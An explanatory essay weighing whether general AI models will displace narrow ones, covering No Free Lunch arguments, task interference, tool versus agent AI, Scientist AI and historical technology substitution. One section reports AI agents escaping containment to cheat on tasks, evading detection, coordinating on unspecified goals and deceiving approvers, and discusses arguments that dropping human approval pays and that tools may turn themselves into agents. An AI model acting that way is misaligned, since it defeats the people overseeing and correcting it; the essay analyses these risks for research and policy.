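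The theorem gives specialised algorithms no advantage over general ones. Averaged over all possible problems, an algorithm designed for proteins does no better than one designed for everything, and neither does better than guessing. Goldfeder and colleagues mostly rely on the weaker claim that an algorithm does well when it suits the problem. That is true, but an algorithm can suit many problems if they have something in common.

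Real problems have a lot in common, so the average over all possible problems is a poor guide to them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives an example. If every sequence of sky colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect blue tomorrow instead of green. Almost all of the possible sequences have no pattern to learn from.

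Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues make this precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million alternating ones and zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. Among all strings of a given length, at most about one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real data usually compress far more than that, so they belong to a tiny, unusually orderly part of the space that the theorem averages over.

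Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether data from different fields have similar structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, and turned each row into a small picture, with one pixel per column. They then trained a network designed for photographs to classify the pictures. Nearby pixels had no special relationship, so the design was badly suited to the job, but the network still performed well on new examples. The researchers attribute almost all of this performance to the network's bias towards simple patterns.

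A similar result holds for search problems, such as finding the highest point on a map. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes exactly when all search methods are equally good. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the heights on any map must produce another map in the set. Real landscapes fail this test because neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and shuffling would destroy that pattern. The same pattern makes walking uphill a sensible way to find a peak. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem people actually face are unlikely to meet the shuffling condition.

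Wolpert agrees that the theorem does not claim all problems are equally likely, and describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool. But he warns that showing the world to be orderly is not enough to choose an algorithm, because someone still has to show that the algorithm suits that kind of order. Experiments like the one with airline delays help to show this, though they support a general method of learning more than a general model. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks for particular datasets, and a company could likewise use one method to build a hundred narrow systems.

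Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 after LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he argued that a general design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and foundation models both come close to this.

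Goldfeder and colleagues reply that time and memory are always limited, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both sides can be right, because Hassabis means what a design could learn in principle and they mean what a system can do in practice. But they are again measuring generality against every possible problem. The jobs people want done are also a tiny fraction of those problems, and a model that covered only those jobs would be general enough to replace many narrow systems.

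### Interference between tasks

The better argument for separate models is that tasks can interfere with each other during training, when a small change to the model's parameters that helps with one task can make another worse. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) concludes that related tasks can reuse the same capacity, while weakly related ones have to compete for it. By that account, proteins and laundry would compete for capacity because they have little in common.

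Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied how this competition works. They trained simple models of different sizes on a mixture of 32 tasks, some much rarer than others. Small models used their capacity for the common tasks. They learned a little from each example of a rare task, but training on the common tasks soon erased it. Larger models mastered the common tasks with capacity to spare, so later training disturbed them less and they could build up knowledge of the rare tasks. The researchers found the same pattern in language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters.

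The small models in the simple experiments could have done the rare tasks, but they failed because the common tasks in the mixture competed with the rare ones. This supports building small specialists, since removing the common tasks removes that competition. It also fits Stiles and Wornell's result that a specialist's lead can disappear as general models gain capacity.

Interference can also be slight when tasks require similar skills. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares five copies of a 4-billion-parameter language model, each trained in one area (mathematics, coding, science, following instructions or using software tools), with a sixth copy trained in all five. The mixed model scored 81.2 on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 77.7 for the mathematics specialist, and narrowly beat the tool-use specialist. It was about two points behind the coding specialist on both coding tests.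 The mixed model had more training than any single specialist, which may explain some of its success, but it needed less computing time than the five specialists combined.

Greater size does not always reduce interference. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that interference was worse in a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1.5 billion. After further training, the larger model could do worse than the smaller one when each had many attempts at a problem. Since both were mathematics models, concentrating on one subject does not seem to be enough to prevent interference.

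### How large each service will be

If breadth and specialisation both have advantages, the practical question is how much one system should do before it hands over to another. The economist Robin Hanson took this up in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a response to Drexler's report. Hanson had long argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that a single advance seldom puts one project far ahead of everyone else. He read Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks. A lumpy service covers many tasks and would be much less efficient if split up.

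Several of Drexler's critics expected large systems to do the work of many separate services. The AI researcher Rohin Shah predicted that once developers could build a single agent, it would outperform a collection of services at most tasks, because systems that learn a whole job from start to finish had already overtaken more structured ones in vision and language. Another critic whom Hanson quotes pointed out that merging services may be more efficient if many of them need similar abilities.

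Hanson compared this with the old question of why firms are not larger. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but most scholars today do not think that unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm tends to do work itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or would be hard to write a contract for, and to buy the rest from other firms. Hanson thought that people who expected one enormous AI system were repeating Marx's mistake and underestimating how much internal structure large software needs.

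A general AI system would probably continue to use narrow systems for tasks that are easy to hand over, when the narrow system is more accurate or cheaper. Predicting a protein's structure is one such task, because the request is a sequence of amino acids and the answer is a shape. Revising a letter in the middle of a delicate negotiation is much harder to hand over, since a specialised system would need almost all the information the general system has about the people involved. The general system would therefore probably revise the letter itself.

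But firms differ from AI systems because they cannot hire one person who has mastered every trade and then copy that person a million times. A company with a sufficiently good general model can do something close to this, which removes one of the main reasons firms buy from specialists. On the other hand, AI could make it much cheaper to find a specialist, describe a job and check the result, which would favour smaller services. Hanson's comparison identifies the costs that matter, but we cannot tell from the history of firms which of them AI will reduce more.

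## Can AI that only advises compete with AI that acts?

When one system hands a job to another, someone still has to decide what to do with the answer. Many people expect AI that acts on its own answers to take customers from AI that only advises. That would threaten many narrow systems, since what they produce, such as fraud scores, scan readings and suggested routes, is advice.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

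The idea that advanced AI should be a tool owes much to Holden Karnofsky's 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was assessing the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute assumed that such AI would be an agent.

His example of a tool was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores each one on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that it could serve by tricking the driver. Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that share a first step:

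1. Calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the data available.
2. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely effects and some good alternatives. An agent carries the action out.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of the second to write. Karnofsky believed they could separate them in most or all modern software, and concluded that a tool should be "our default picture" of general AI. He also suspected, less confidently, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing anything. He argued that a general tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, because people could examine its reasoning without worrying that it was deliberately misleading them.

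Some critics had told Karnofsky that scoring options well may require new data, and that gathering data is itself an action. He answered that a tool works with the data it has and can recommend how to collect more if that would help, and that its users can let it do more of the collecting as they learn which steps are safe. This is sensible, but a tool that collects its own data is already acting to a small extent, which blurs his distinction between AI that advises and AI that acts.

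His default picture also leaves out a lot of ordinary software that acts without approval. Anti-lock brakes reduce brake pressure while the driver's foot is still on the pedal, and mail servers discard spam before the recipient sees it. We notice programs more when they show us their results, so tools seem more typical than they are.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools commercially and will also be more intelligent. The commercial argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a person has to approve each action, and this takes up a fraction h of the total time. If the AI's part of the work becomes s times as fast, then

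speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If human oversight takes up a fraction h of the time a task needs, the whole task cannot become more than 1/h times faster, however much faster the AI becomes. Gwern gives the example of a program that trades shares in fractions of a second. If human oversight accounts for half of the delay (h = 0.5), the program can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, and competitors without that oversight will exceed that limit.

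The reward for removing the person grows as the AI improves. Say a job takes the AI ten minutes and the person who approves it another ten:

| AI's time | Approval time | Total | Speed-up so far | Further speed-up from dropping approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 1.8 | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 1.98 | 101 times |

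Suppose human approval takes as long as the AI's own work. A rival that uses the same AI but skips approval would finish the job twice as fast. If the AI then became a hundred times faster and approval still took as long as before, the rival would finish 101 times as fast.

The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People who follow a program's advice all day can also lose the skill they need to check it, as drivers do when they rely on satellite navigation.

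However, approval only slows work substantially when it takes up much of the total time. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and a committee spends one week deciding whether to pursue the compound that an AI recommends, abolishing the committee saves about 0.2% of the time. Firms can also reduce approval time by checking fewer decisions. If the person in the table approved only one job in 20, the average approval time per job would start at 30 seconds instead of ten minutes, and the limit on the speed-up would rise from 2 to 21. But the system would then act alone on the other 19 jobs, making it an agent for most of its work.

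Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents to AI that only advises, unless the agents are considerably worse, because people want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for directions, for example, would usually rather arrive without having to drive. He accepts that laws, unusual circumstances and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

### Choosing what to learn from

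Gwern puts more weight on his claim that agents will be better at inference, or drawing conclusions from evidence. As it learns and calculates, a system can choose which part of a picture to examine closely, how long to work on a hard problem, which examples to study, which experiment to try next and even how to design its own network. A system that chooses well will get more out of the same data and computing time.

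Researchers call one version of this active learning, in which the learner chooses what to test. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a part fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time halves the uncertainty, so ten tests narrow the answer to about one degree. If the engineer picked temperatures at random, it would take roughly a thousand tests. In general, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε with random choices, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) with good ones.

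DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, shows a similar advantage. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never came up in those records. The advantage is even clearer for a robot arm. Random movements would almost never pick up an object, so data from them would contain hardly any successes to learn from. An arm can make progress by trying its best guess and using the result to adjust its next attempt.

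Gwern concedes that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. A bigger problem for his argument is that most of these choices don't directly affect anything outside the computer. A program can decide where to look in a scan and still only report its findings to a doctor. A chess engine that learned by playing itself can be used only to recommend moves. Systems do benefit from making choices during training, but a company can train one this way and then sell it as an adviser.

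Some learning requires new experiments in the outside world, but a person can run the experiments that an AI tool recommends. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system that only estimates probabilities can design scientific experiments. Having a person run them works well for a few large experiments. If a discovery takes a thousand small ones, each depending on the last, waiting for a person every time would be a serious handicap. In these cases, the claim about intelligence is again mostly a claim about delay.

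### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves like a tool. So anything a tool can do, some agent can do too:

best result from any agent ≥ best result from any tool

If acting doesn't help, the two are equal. If it does, the agent wins.

The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may produce neither. Gwern himself states two conditions, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring. An agent that hasn't learned when to hold back may do worse than a tool that can only advise.

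The proof also leaves out the costs of letting an AI act, which can determine whether an agent is a better purchase than a tool. A bank that lets an agent move money has to monitor it even on days when it moves none. Suppose the agent earns the bank $2 more per job than a tool would, or $20,000 more a year over 10,000 jobs. If it has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that costs $3 million, the expected loss is $30,000 a year, and the bank should keep the tool. If the chance were 0.5%, the agent would come out $5,000 ahead, less the cost of monitoring.

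The risk is not negligible at present. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated on goals that nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. He suggests that training by trial and error is largely responsible, because it rewards a model for choosing actions by their effects, and some of the rewards depend on approval from people the model can flatter or deceive. If he is right, an agent that could in principle behave like a harmless tool may have learned to behave differently.

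### A narrow system can act

Even if Gwern is right that AI that acts will outcompete AI that only advises, the winning agents could be narrow. Several of his examples are narrow, including the share-trading program and AlphaGo. For people who don't want to drive, the natural successor to the route planner is the self-driving car, which is just as narrow.

Delay could favour general agents when people have to move results between narrow ones. Suppose a firm uses five narrow agents to arrange a business trip, and an employee has to copy the results from each one into the next. The copying slows the work down, even though no one has to approve anything. A general agent could do the whole job without these handovers. But it could also call the five narrow agents itself and pass the results between them, much as Drexler expected of his AI services.

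AI agents could also increase the use of narrow tools, because an agent can act on a tool's advice without the delay that a person would cause. Gwern, who expects agents to outcompete AI that only advises, lists the use of external software and databases among the skills that make agents more capable.

### Tools that turn into agents

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a sufficiently capable tool may not stay a tool. When users ask it for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI itself, which is clever, fast and possibly able to improve. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. This might not be explicit in the plan. It could be a side effect of a complicated scheme, or the plan could lead people to consult the AI constantly and do whatever it recommends.

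One commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default. They argued that telling it to make a million paperclips and then stop should not produce an agent that makes paperclips forever, because that agent would not stop as instructed. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan that makes it an agent and then stop. Another commenter thought that future tools would probably develop from earlier ones that had not become agents, and that Armstrong should define when a tool becomes an agent before imagining how it might fail.

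Armstrong's argument depends on a system being able to consider changes to itself as part of a plan. Google Maps can't do this because it only searches for routes through a network of roads. The danger he describes therefore applies mainly to general tools, which gives people who want only advice a reason to get it from narrow ones.

People can also turn a tool into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could write software that repeatedly asks a question-answering system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and reports back what happened. The software and the system together form an agent, even though the system only answers questions. Karnofsky's separation between calculating and executing makes this easy, because anyone who can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display can also do the reverse.

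### Staying with tools by choice

Some researchers want developers to hold back from general agents even if agents would sell better. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and make predictions but have no goals. They break agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, and argue that the worst dangers require all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its actions would be limited to estimating how likely an answer is to be true. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it to check what other AI systems propose to do.

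*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. It would treat most texts as evidence that someone made a claim, and separately estimate whether the claim is true, instead of learning to continue human writing. This should stop it from picking up the writers' goals. Developers would also never reward a prediction for what it causes. If they did, a system that forecast bank failures might learn to make forecasts that start bank runs.

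The paper proves a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of some specified harm too much even behind a safety filter. In simplified form:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training starts, R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of training error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not give values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. Both claims are plausible, but the strength of the guarantee depends on them.

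The guarantee also covers only the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on it. This matters for competition with agents because customers who want work done will need something to act on the predictions. The plan is to put any agency in separate, auditable software and have the predictor check each proposed action. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and Scientist AI forecasts the likely consequences before the agent acts.

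Used this way, Scientist AI could avoid much of the delay in Gwern's argument, because an automatic check can be far quicker than a person. Its ability to compete with unchecked agents would then depend on cost. A firm would in effect be buying both an agent and a tool to check it, and the checks could be expensive because, according to Bengio and colleagues, the checking system must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises.

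Bengio and colleagues also see a place for narrow agents, such as self-driving cars and robots that help to discover drugs. Developers could train one on limited data or distil it from a general system, then restrict its actions to its own field. An agent without knowledge of persuasion or hacking could be superhuman at its job and still be unable to escape human control on its own. But several narrow agents with complementary skills might escape together, so the researchers consider a system with no agency the safest kind.

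Aguirre also wants to keep these benefits. In *Keep the Future Human*, he worries about AI that is highly intelligent, general and autonomous, and he would let developers build powerful systems that lack at least one of these traits. A self-driving car and a general adviser could both qualify. He wants governments to enforce the boundary with limits on computing power and strict legal liability, so the policy does not depend on companies' goodwill. Under such rules, narrow systems would survive partly because the law kept general agents from competing with them.

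### Competition and the agents of 2026

The usual reply is that competition will undo any such restraint. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, points out that companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. In January 2025, for instance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Bengio and colleagues also worry that commercial and military rivalry favors more autonomous AI. They see global coordination as the only solution, and hope that safer ways to get the benefits of AI will make agreement easier.

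Karnofsky has moved some way towards his critics. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. The longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, may make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had also expected people to be able to see how an AI reached its answers, but deep learning made this look very hard. He still held to the idea of tools, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

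Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, doubts that voluntary restraint would achieve much. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* summarises his view that many developers do not want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or are willing to accept them. Little would change if the cautious developers withdrew. An agreement among companies that would all prefer to slow down cannot solve this problem, but enforceable rules might if they also bound the companies that want to race.

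Supporters of restraint have more money than they used to. Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. PR Newswire's Chinese-language press release *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺* announced in September 2026 that Canada and Germany had committed up to $300 million to LawZero. The funding will help test whether Scientist AI works, but it does not give anyone a reason to stop buying agents.

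In 2023, 11 years after Karnofsky's essay, contributors to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* disagreed about who had made the better forecast. One thought AI was clearly heading towards agents. Another found the systems of the time far more general than Karnofsky's side had expected but "extremely non-agentic", and was tempted to call it a draw. The first contributor promised to admit to having been very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions on their own.

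It took less than five years for OpenAI and Meta to offer general agents, called Dots and Muse, to ordinary consumers. Gwern was right that buyers would want systems that act, and Karnofsky's default picture no longer describes the leading products. But Karnofsky was also right that calculating can be separated from acting, so companies could sell agents and still offer AI that only advises.

An agent also does not have to act alone at every step. Suppose one spends 20 minutes comparing flights and then waits one minute for its user to approve the purchase. Removing the approval would save less than 5% of the time, while keeping it can prevent the purchase of a ticket to the wrong city. A firm can let its agent search freely but require a person's consent before it spends money or deletes files. The agent then only advises at the points where mistakes are most serious. A law can require the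 same check of every firm in a market, so that none gains customers by skipping it. Such rules are much harder to maintain in share trading or war, where a delay of seconds can decide the outcome and the law does not reach some competitors.

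## Does a new technology push the old one out? Two readings of history

The arguments so far about narrow and general AI are mostly forecasts about systems only a few years old. Older technologies have a much longer record. Some researchers conclude from it that a better technology, once it gains a foothold, eventually takes the whole market. Others point out that people still use a lot of old technology, sometimes more of it than ever. The two sides disagree partly because they count different things.

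### Substitution that runs to completion

In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971) proposed an equation for how one technology replaces another and showed that it fitted a wide variety of cases, including new ways of making steel, turpentine and paint. They assumed that once a new technology has a few per cent of the market, it will eventually take all of it.

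If f is the new technology's share and 1 − f is the old one's, the model is

f/(1 − f) = exp(b(t − t₀))

The left-hand side is the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's. On the right, t is the date, t₀ is the date when the two shares are equal, and b sets the speed of the change. The ratio grows by the same percentage every year, but the new technology's share follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again when few users of the old technology remain.

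At a share of 10% the ratio is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9, so it has to grow 81-fold in between. The time this takes is

ln(81)/b ≈ 4.39/b

Imagine that general AI models do 5% of a country's commercial translation one year and 20% five years later. The ratio of new to old has gone from 1/19 to 1/4, a 4.75-fold increase, so b = ln(4.75)/5, or about 0.31. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% takes about 14 years. The general models would reach half the market four or five years after they reached 20%, and 90% about seven years after that.

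This forecast assumes that general models will eventually do all the translation. If their share were instead following an S-curve that levels off at 40%, the early figures would look almost the same. Halfway through the first five years, the share would be 10.3% on the curve that reaches 100% and 11.0% on the curve that levels off at 40%, a difference few market surveys could detect. Five years after the 20% mark, though, the share would be 54% on the first curve and 35% on the second. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, recalls Fisher and Pry's warning that a substitution can stop before it is complete when parts of a market are "locked".

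### The energy forecast

The most ambitious use of the model was in energy. In the 1970s the physicist Cesare Marchetti and his colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, treated wood, coal, oil and gas as technologies competing for one market. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) adapts the equation because more than two sources usually had large shares at once. In this version, new sources rise and old ones decline along Fisher–Pry curves, and the oldest source that is still growing gets whatever is left. For instance, if the curves give wood 10%, oil 20% and gas 5%, coal gets the remaining 65%.

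The curves fit past data impressively well. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the energy system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". They examined about 300 cases, covering the whole world, single countries and parts of the energy industry such as electricity. Worldwide, a new energy source took about a century to go from 1% of the market to 50%. Wars and depressions changed how much energy people used but had little lasting effect on each source's share. Curves fitted only to data from 1900 to 1920 came close to the actual shares 50 years later, although natural gas was off by about 7 percentage points.

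The 300 cases are weaker evidence than 300 independent cases would be, because they came from 60 sets of data and many covered the same fuels in overlapping groups of countries, or the same country with one fuel left out. There was also some doubt about why the curves should be so regular. In an earlier summary with the same title, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) offered an economic explanation. An industry has to pay for its growth out of its own profits, so one with lower costs will grow faster. If that is right, b depends on the average cost advantage, and a lasting change in relative costs would bend the curve.

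Marchetti and Nakicenovic then extended the curves into the future. They expected coal to fade fairly quickly and natural gas to become dominant. In West Germany, the curves had oil virtually disappearing by 2000, which led them to wonder what cars would run on. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compare Marchetti's forecast for the world with what happened by the end of the century, following an earlier critique by the energy researcher Vaclav Smil:

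| Source | Forecast share of world energy | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |

The shares had barely moved since the mid-1980s. Smil's possible explanations include a worldwide revival of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's surprising gains in efficiency. Marchetti's model did not hold through events like these, though he had some reason to expect it would, since it had held through two world wars.

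Later attempts to rescue the model change which energy sources count as competitors. Devezas and colleagues treat oil and gas as one source and add energy efficiency as another. If the economy gets 1.5 times as much output from each unit of energy, they divide a fuel's 45% share by 1.5, leaving 30%, and credit the other 15 percentage points to efficiency. Modis, who calls the original model "unquestionably no longer valid", combines oil with coal instead, because both pollute heavily. Both groupings produce smoother curves, but the researchers chose them after seeing where the old curves had failed.

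Modis's version was wrong about coal. It put coal at 157 exajoules in 2025 and falling (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) reports that coal reached a record 166 exajoules that year.

The model probably works best when the new technology does exactly the same job as the old one, as a new kind of steel furnace does. Coal, oil and gas each do several jobs, and a fuel that loses one can keep or gain another. Narrow AI systems also do very different jobs, from judging payments to steering cars, so forecasting their decline with a single curve would be about as risky as using Marchetti's curve for coal.

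### A falling share of a growing market

Narrow systems can do more work even as their share of it falls, and the Fisher–Pry model shows how long this can last for any old technology in a growing market. Say the whole market grows at a rate g. In the model, the old technology's share shrinks at a rate of b × f, which is slow while the newcomer is small and faster later. The quantity of the old technology therefore changes at the rate

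g − b × f

This is positive until f = g/b, so use of the old technology peaks when the new one's share reaches g/b.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic's figures show how late that can be. A century to go from 1% to 50% implies that b is about 0.046, and world energy use grew by about 2.2% a year until the Second World War. With only two sources, use of the old one would peak when the newcomer had about 48% of the market. Starting from a market of 100 units:

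| Years | New source's share | Whole market | Quantity of the old source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 99 |
| 50 | 9% | 297 | 270 |
| 100 | 50% | 881 | 441 |
| 150 | 91% | 2,616 | 239 |
| 200 | 99% | 7,766 | 78 |

After 150 years the old source has only 9% of the market, but people use more than twice as much of it as they did at the start.

If g is larger than b, the quantity never peaks. For example, the amount of work people give to AI might double every two years, which makes g about 0.35. If general models replaced narrow ones at the speed in the translation example, where b is 0.31, narrow systems would do more work every year even after their share had fallen to 1%. No market can double every two years forever, so the quantity would eventually fall if the substitution continued. But the decline could begin long after most people had stopped thinking of narrow systems as important.

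Coal shows that the use of an older fuel can grow even as its share falls. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world used a record 8.84 billion tonnes of coal in 2025. Its *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts another record of 8.94 billion tonnes in 2026, partly because conflict in the Middle East has made gas more expensive. Whether coal use falls in 2027 depends largely on whether gas shipments recover.

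Yet coal lost share in 2025. Coal use grew by 0.7% while total energy supply grew by 1.7%, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Renewables supplied 34% of electricity and coal 33%, and Energy Connects' *Renewables Topped Coal in Global Power Mix in 2025, Ember Says* (2026) notes that renewables had not been ahead since 1919. Coal-fired generation fell that year, but growth in other uses of coal, such as making chemicals in China, more than offset the decline.

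Neither the share nor the tonnage measures how much of the old technology would have been used without the newer one. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) estimates that solar panels, wind turbines, electric cars and other clean technologies deployed since 2019 avoided fossil fuel use equal to about 7% of the world total in 2025. The coal avoided was more than India's total coal consumption. So a new technology can displace a lot of an old one even while the old one's use reaches a record.

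### Energy sources that accumulate

In *More and More and More*, Fressoz (2024) argues that historians of energy have gone wrong by studying each source's share of total energy use. These historians describe successive ages of wood, coal and oil, although people now burn more of all three than ever. In *The Accumulation of Energies*, a review of the book, Bickhardt (2024) explains that Fressoz traces this habit partly to Marchetti, who replaced charts of total energy use with charts of each source's share. Bickhardt objects to the book mainly on political grounds and does not dispute the energy figures.

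Fressoz reports that people now cut about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year to burn, three times as much as a century ago, and that wood supplies twice as much energy as nuclear power. He also reports that about 95% of all the coal ever mined was extracted after 1900. Some of this growth reflects the population, which has roughly quadrupled in a century, so the average person burns less wood than before. But Fressoz is interested in climate change and forests, for which the total matters more than the average.

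His explanation is that energy sources need one another. In CNRS News' *The myth of energy transition* (2025), an interview about the book, he points out that British coal mines in the early twentieth century used between 3 and 4.5 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels. A century earlier, the whole country had burned about 3.6 million cubic metres of firewood. Oil did not simply replace coal either, because the cars it powers are made with steel, and steelmakers use coal. Narrow and general AI could grow together in a similar way if general systems call narrow ones, as Drexler expects.

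However, Fressoz's claim is about materials more than machines. He accepts that diesel engines replaced steam engines and that electricity made kerosene lamps obsolete. Oil survived because people found other uses for it. By the 2000s, car headlights alone consumed much more oil than the whole world had in 1900, when almost everyone who used oil used it for lighting. Some materials are exceptions, including whale oil as a source of energy, asbestos after governments banned it, and sheep's wool, whose use has fallen by a third since the 1950s.

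A narrow AI system is more like the lamp than the oil, because its developers built it for one job and it can't easily do another. A bank's records of past frauds might outlast its fraud filter, as oil outlasted the lamp, because engineers could use them to train or test the next system. Fressoz's evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a particular narrow system to survive once something better can do its job, though it gives more reason where the new system depends on the old one, as coal mines depended on timber.

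### Technology in use

Fressoz credits the historian David Edgerton with much of his approach. In *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2007) objects to histories that describe each technology only when it is new. He asks instead what people were using at a given time, and finds that a technology typically peaks decades after its invention. Steam power, for instance, was more important in 1900 than in 1800, both absolutely and relative to other sources of power.

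Horses are one of Edgerton's best examples. He argues that they contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V-2 rocket, which gets a lot of attention in histories of the Second World War. The German army had 1.2 million horses in 1945, according to a 2007 review of his book in the London Review of Books, and it had marched on Moscow with many more horses than Napoleon had. The V-2 used resources that could have built 24,000 fighter aircraft, and more people died making the rockets than were killed by them.

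Other old machines have lasted well beyond the war. Since the late 1960s, factories have made many more bicycles than cars each year. In 2004 NASA launched an experimental aircraft, the X-43A, from a B-52 bomber built in the 1950s. Boeing stopped making B-52s in 1962, but according to the *London Review of Books* reviewer, they dropped 31% of all US bombs in the first Gulf War.

Some technologies decline and then return. Condom sales in the United States fell rapidly in the early 1960s, after the contraceptive pill arrived, and by the end of the decade the pill was more common. The AIDS epidemic reversed the trend. World capacity for making condoms rose from 4.9 billion a year in 1981 to 12 billion in the mid-1990s. The Fisher–Pry model cannot produce such a revival because it assumes that the newer technology's share never falls.

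Edgerton also warns against assuming that a widely used technology must be important. He prefers to compare it with the best alternative, as the economic historian Robert Fogel did with American railways. Fogel estimated that railways had increased the country's output in 1890 by less than 5%, because canals and wagons could have carried much of the traffic. Paper clips are everywhere because they are slightly better than staples or pins for many purposes. Millions of narrow AI systems might likewise remain in use because they are slightly cheaper than general ones, and we would lose very little if they disappeared.

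In a 1913 study of how news travelled in the ancient world, the German newspaper editor Wolfgang Riepl argued that once people have adopted a medium and found it useful, better media never displace it completely and permanently. In his view, the old medium survives alongside the new ones, but its uses have to change. Radio fits this claim, now often called Riepl's law, quite well. Television took over much of radio's evening drama and comedy, but people kept listening to the radio in their cars and kitchens.

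Riepl's law is difficult to refute because a medium with only a few thousand enthusiasts still counts as surviving, and one that has disappeared might come back. Western Union stopped sending telegrams in 2006, but this did not refute the law because other companies continued to offer them. The law is compatible with a route planner being used for most journeys or only as a backup, but the difference matters a great deal to the firm that sells it.

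### Survivors and the technologies nobody remembers
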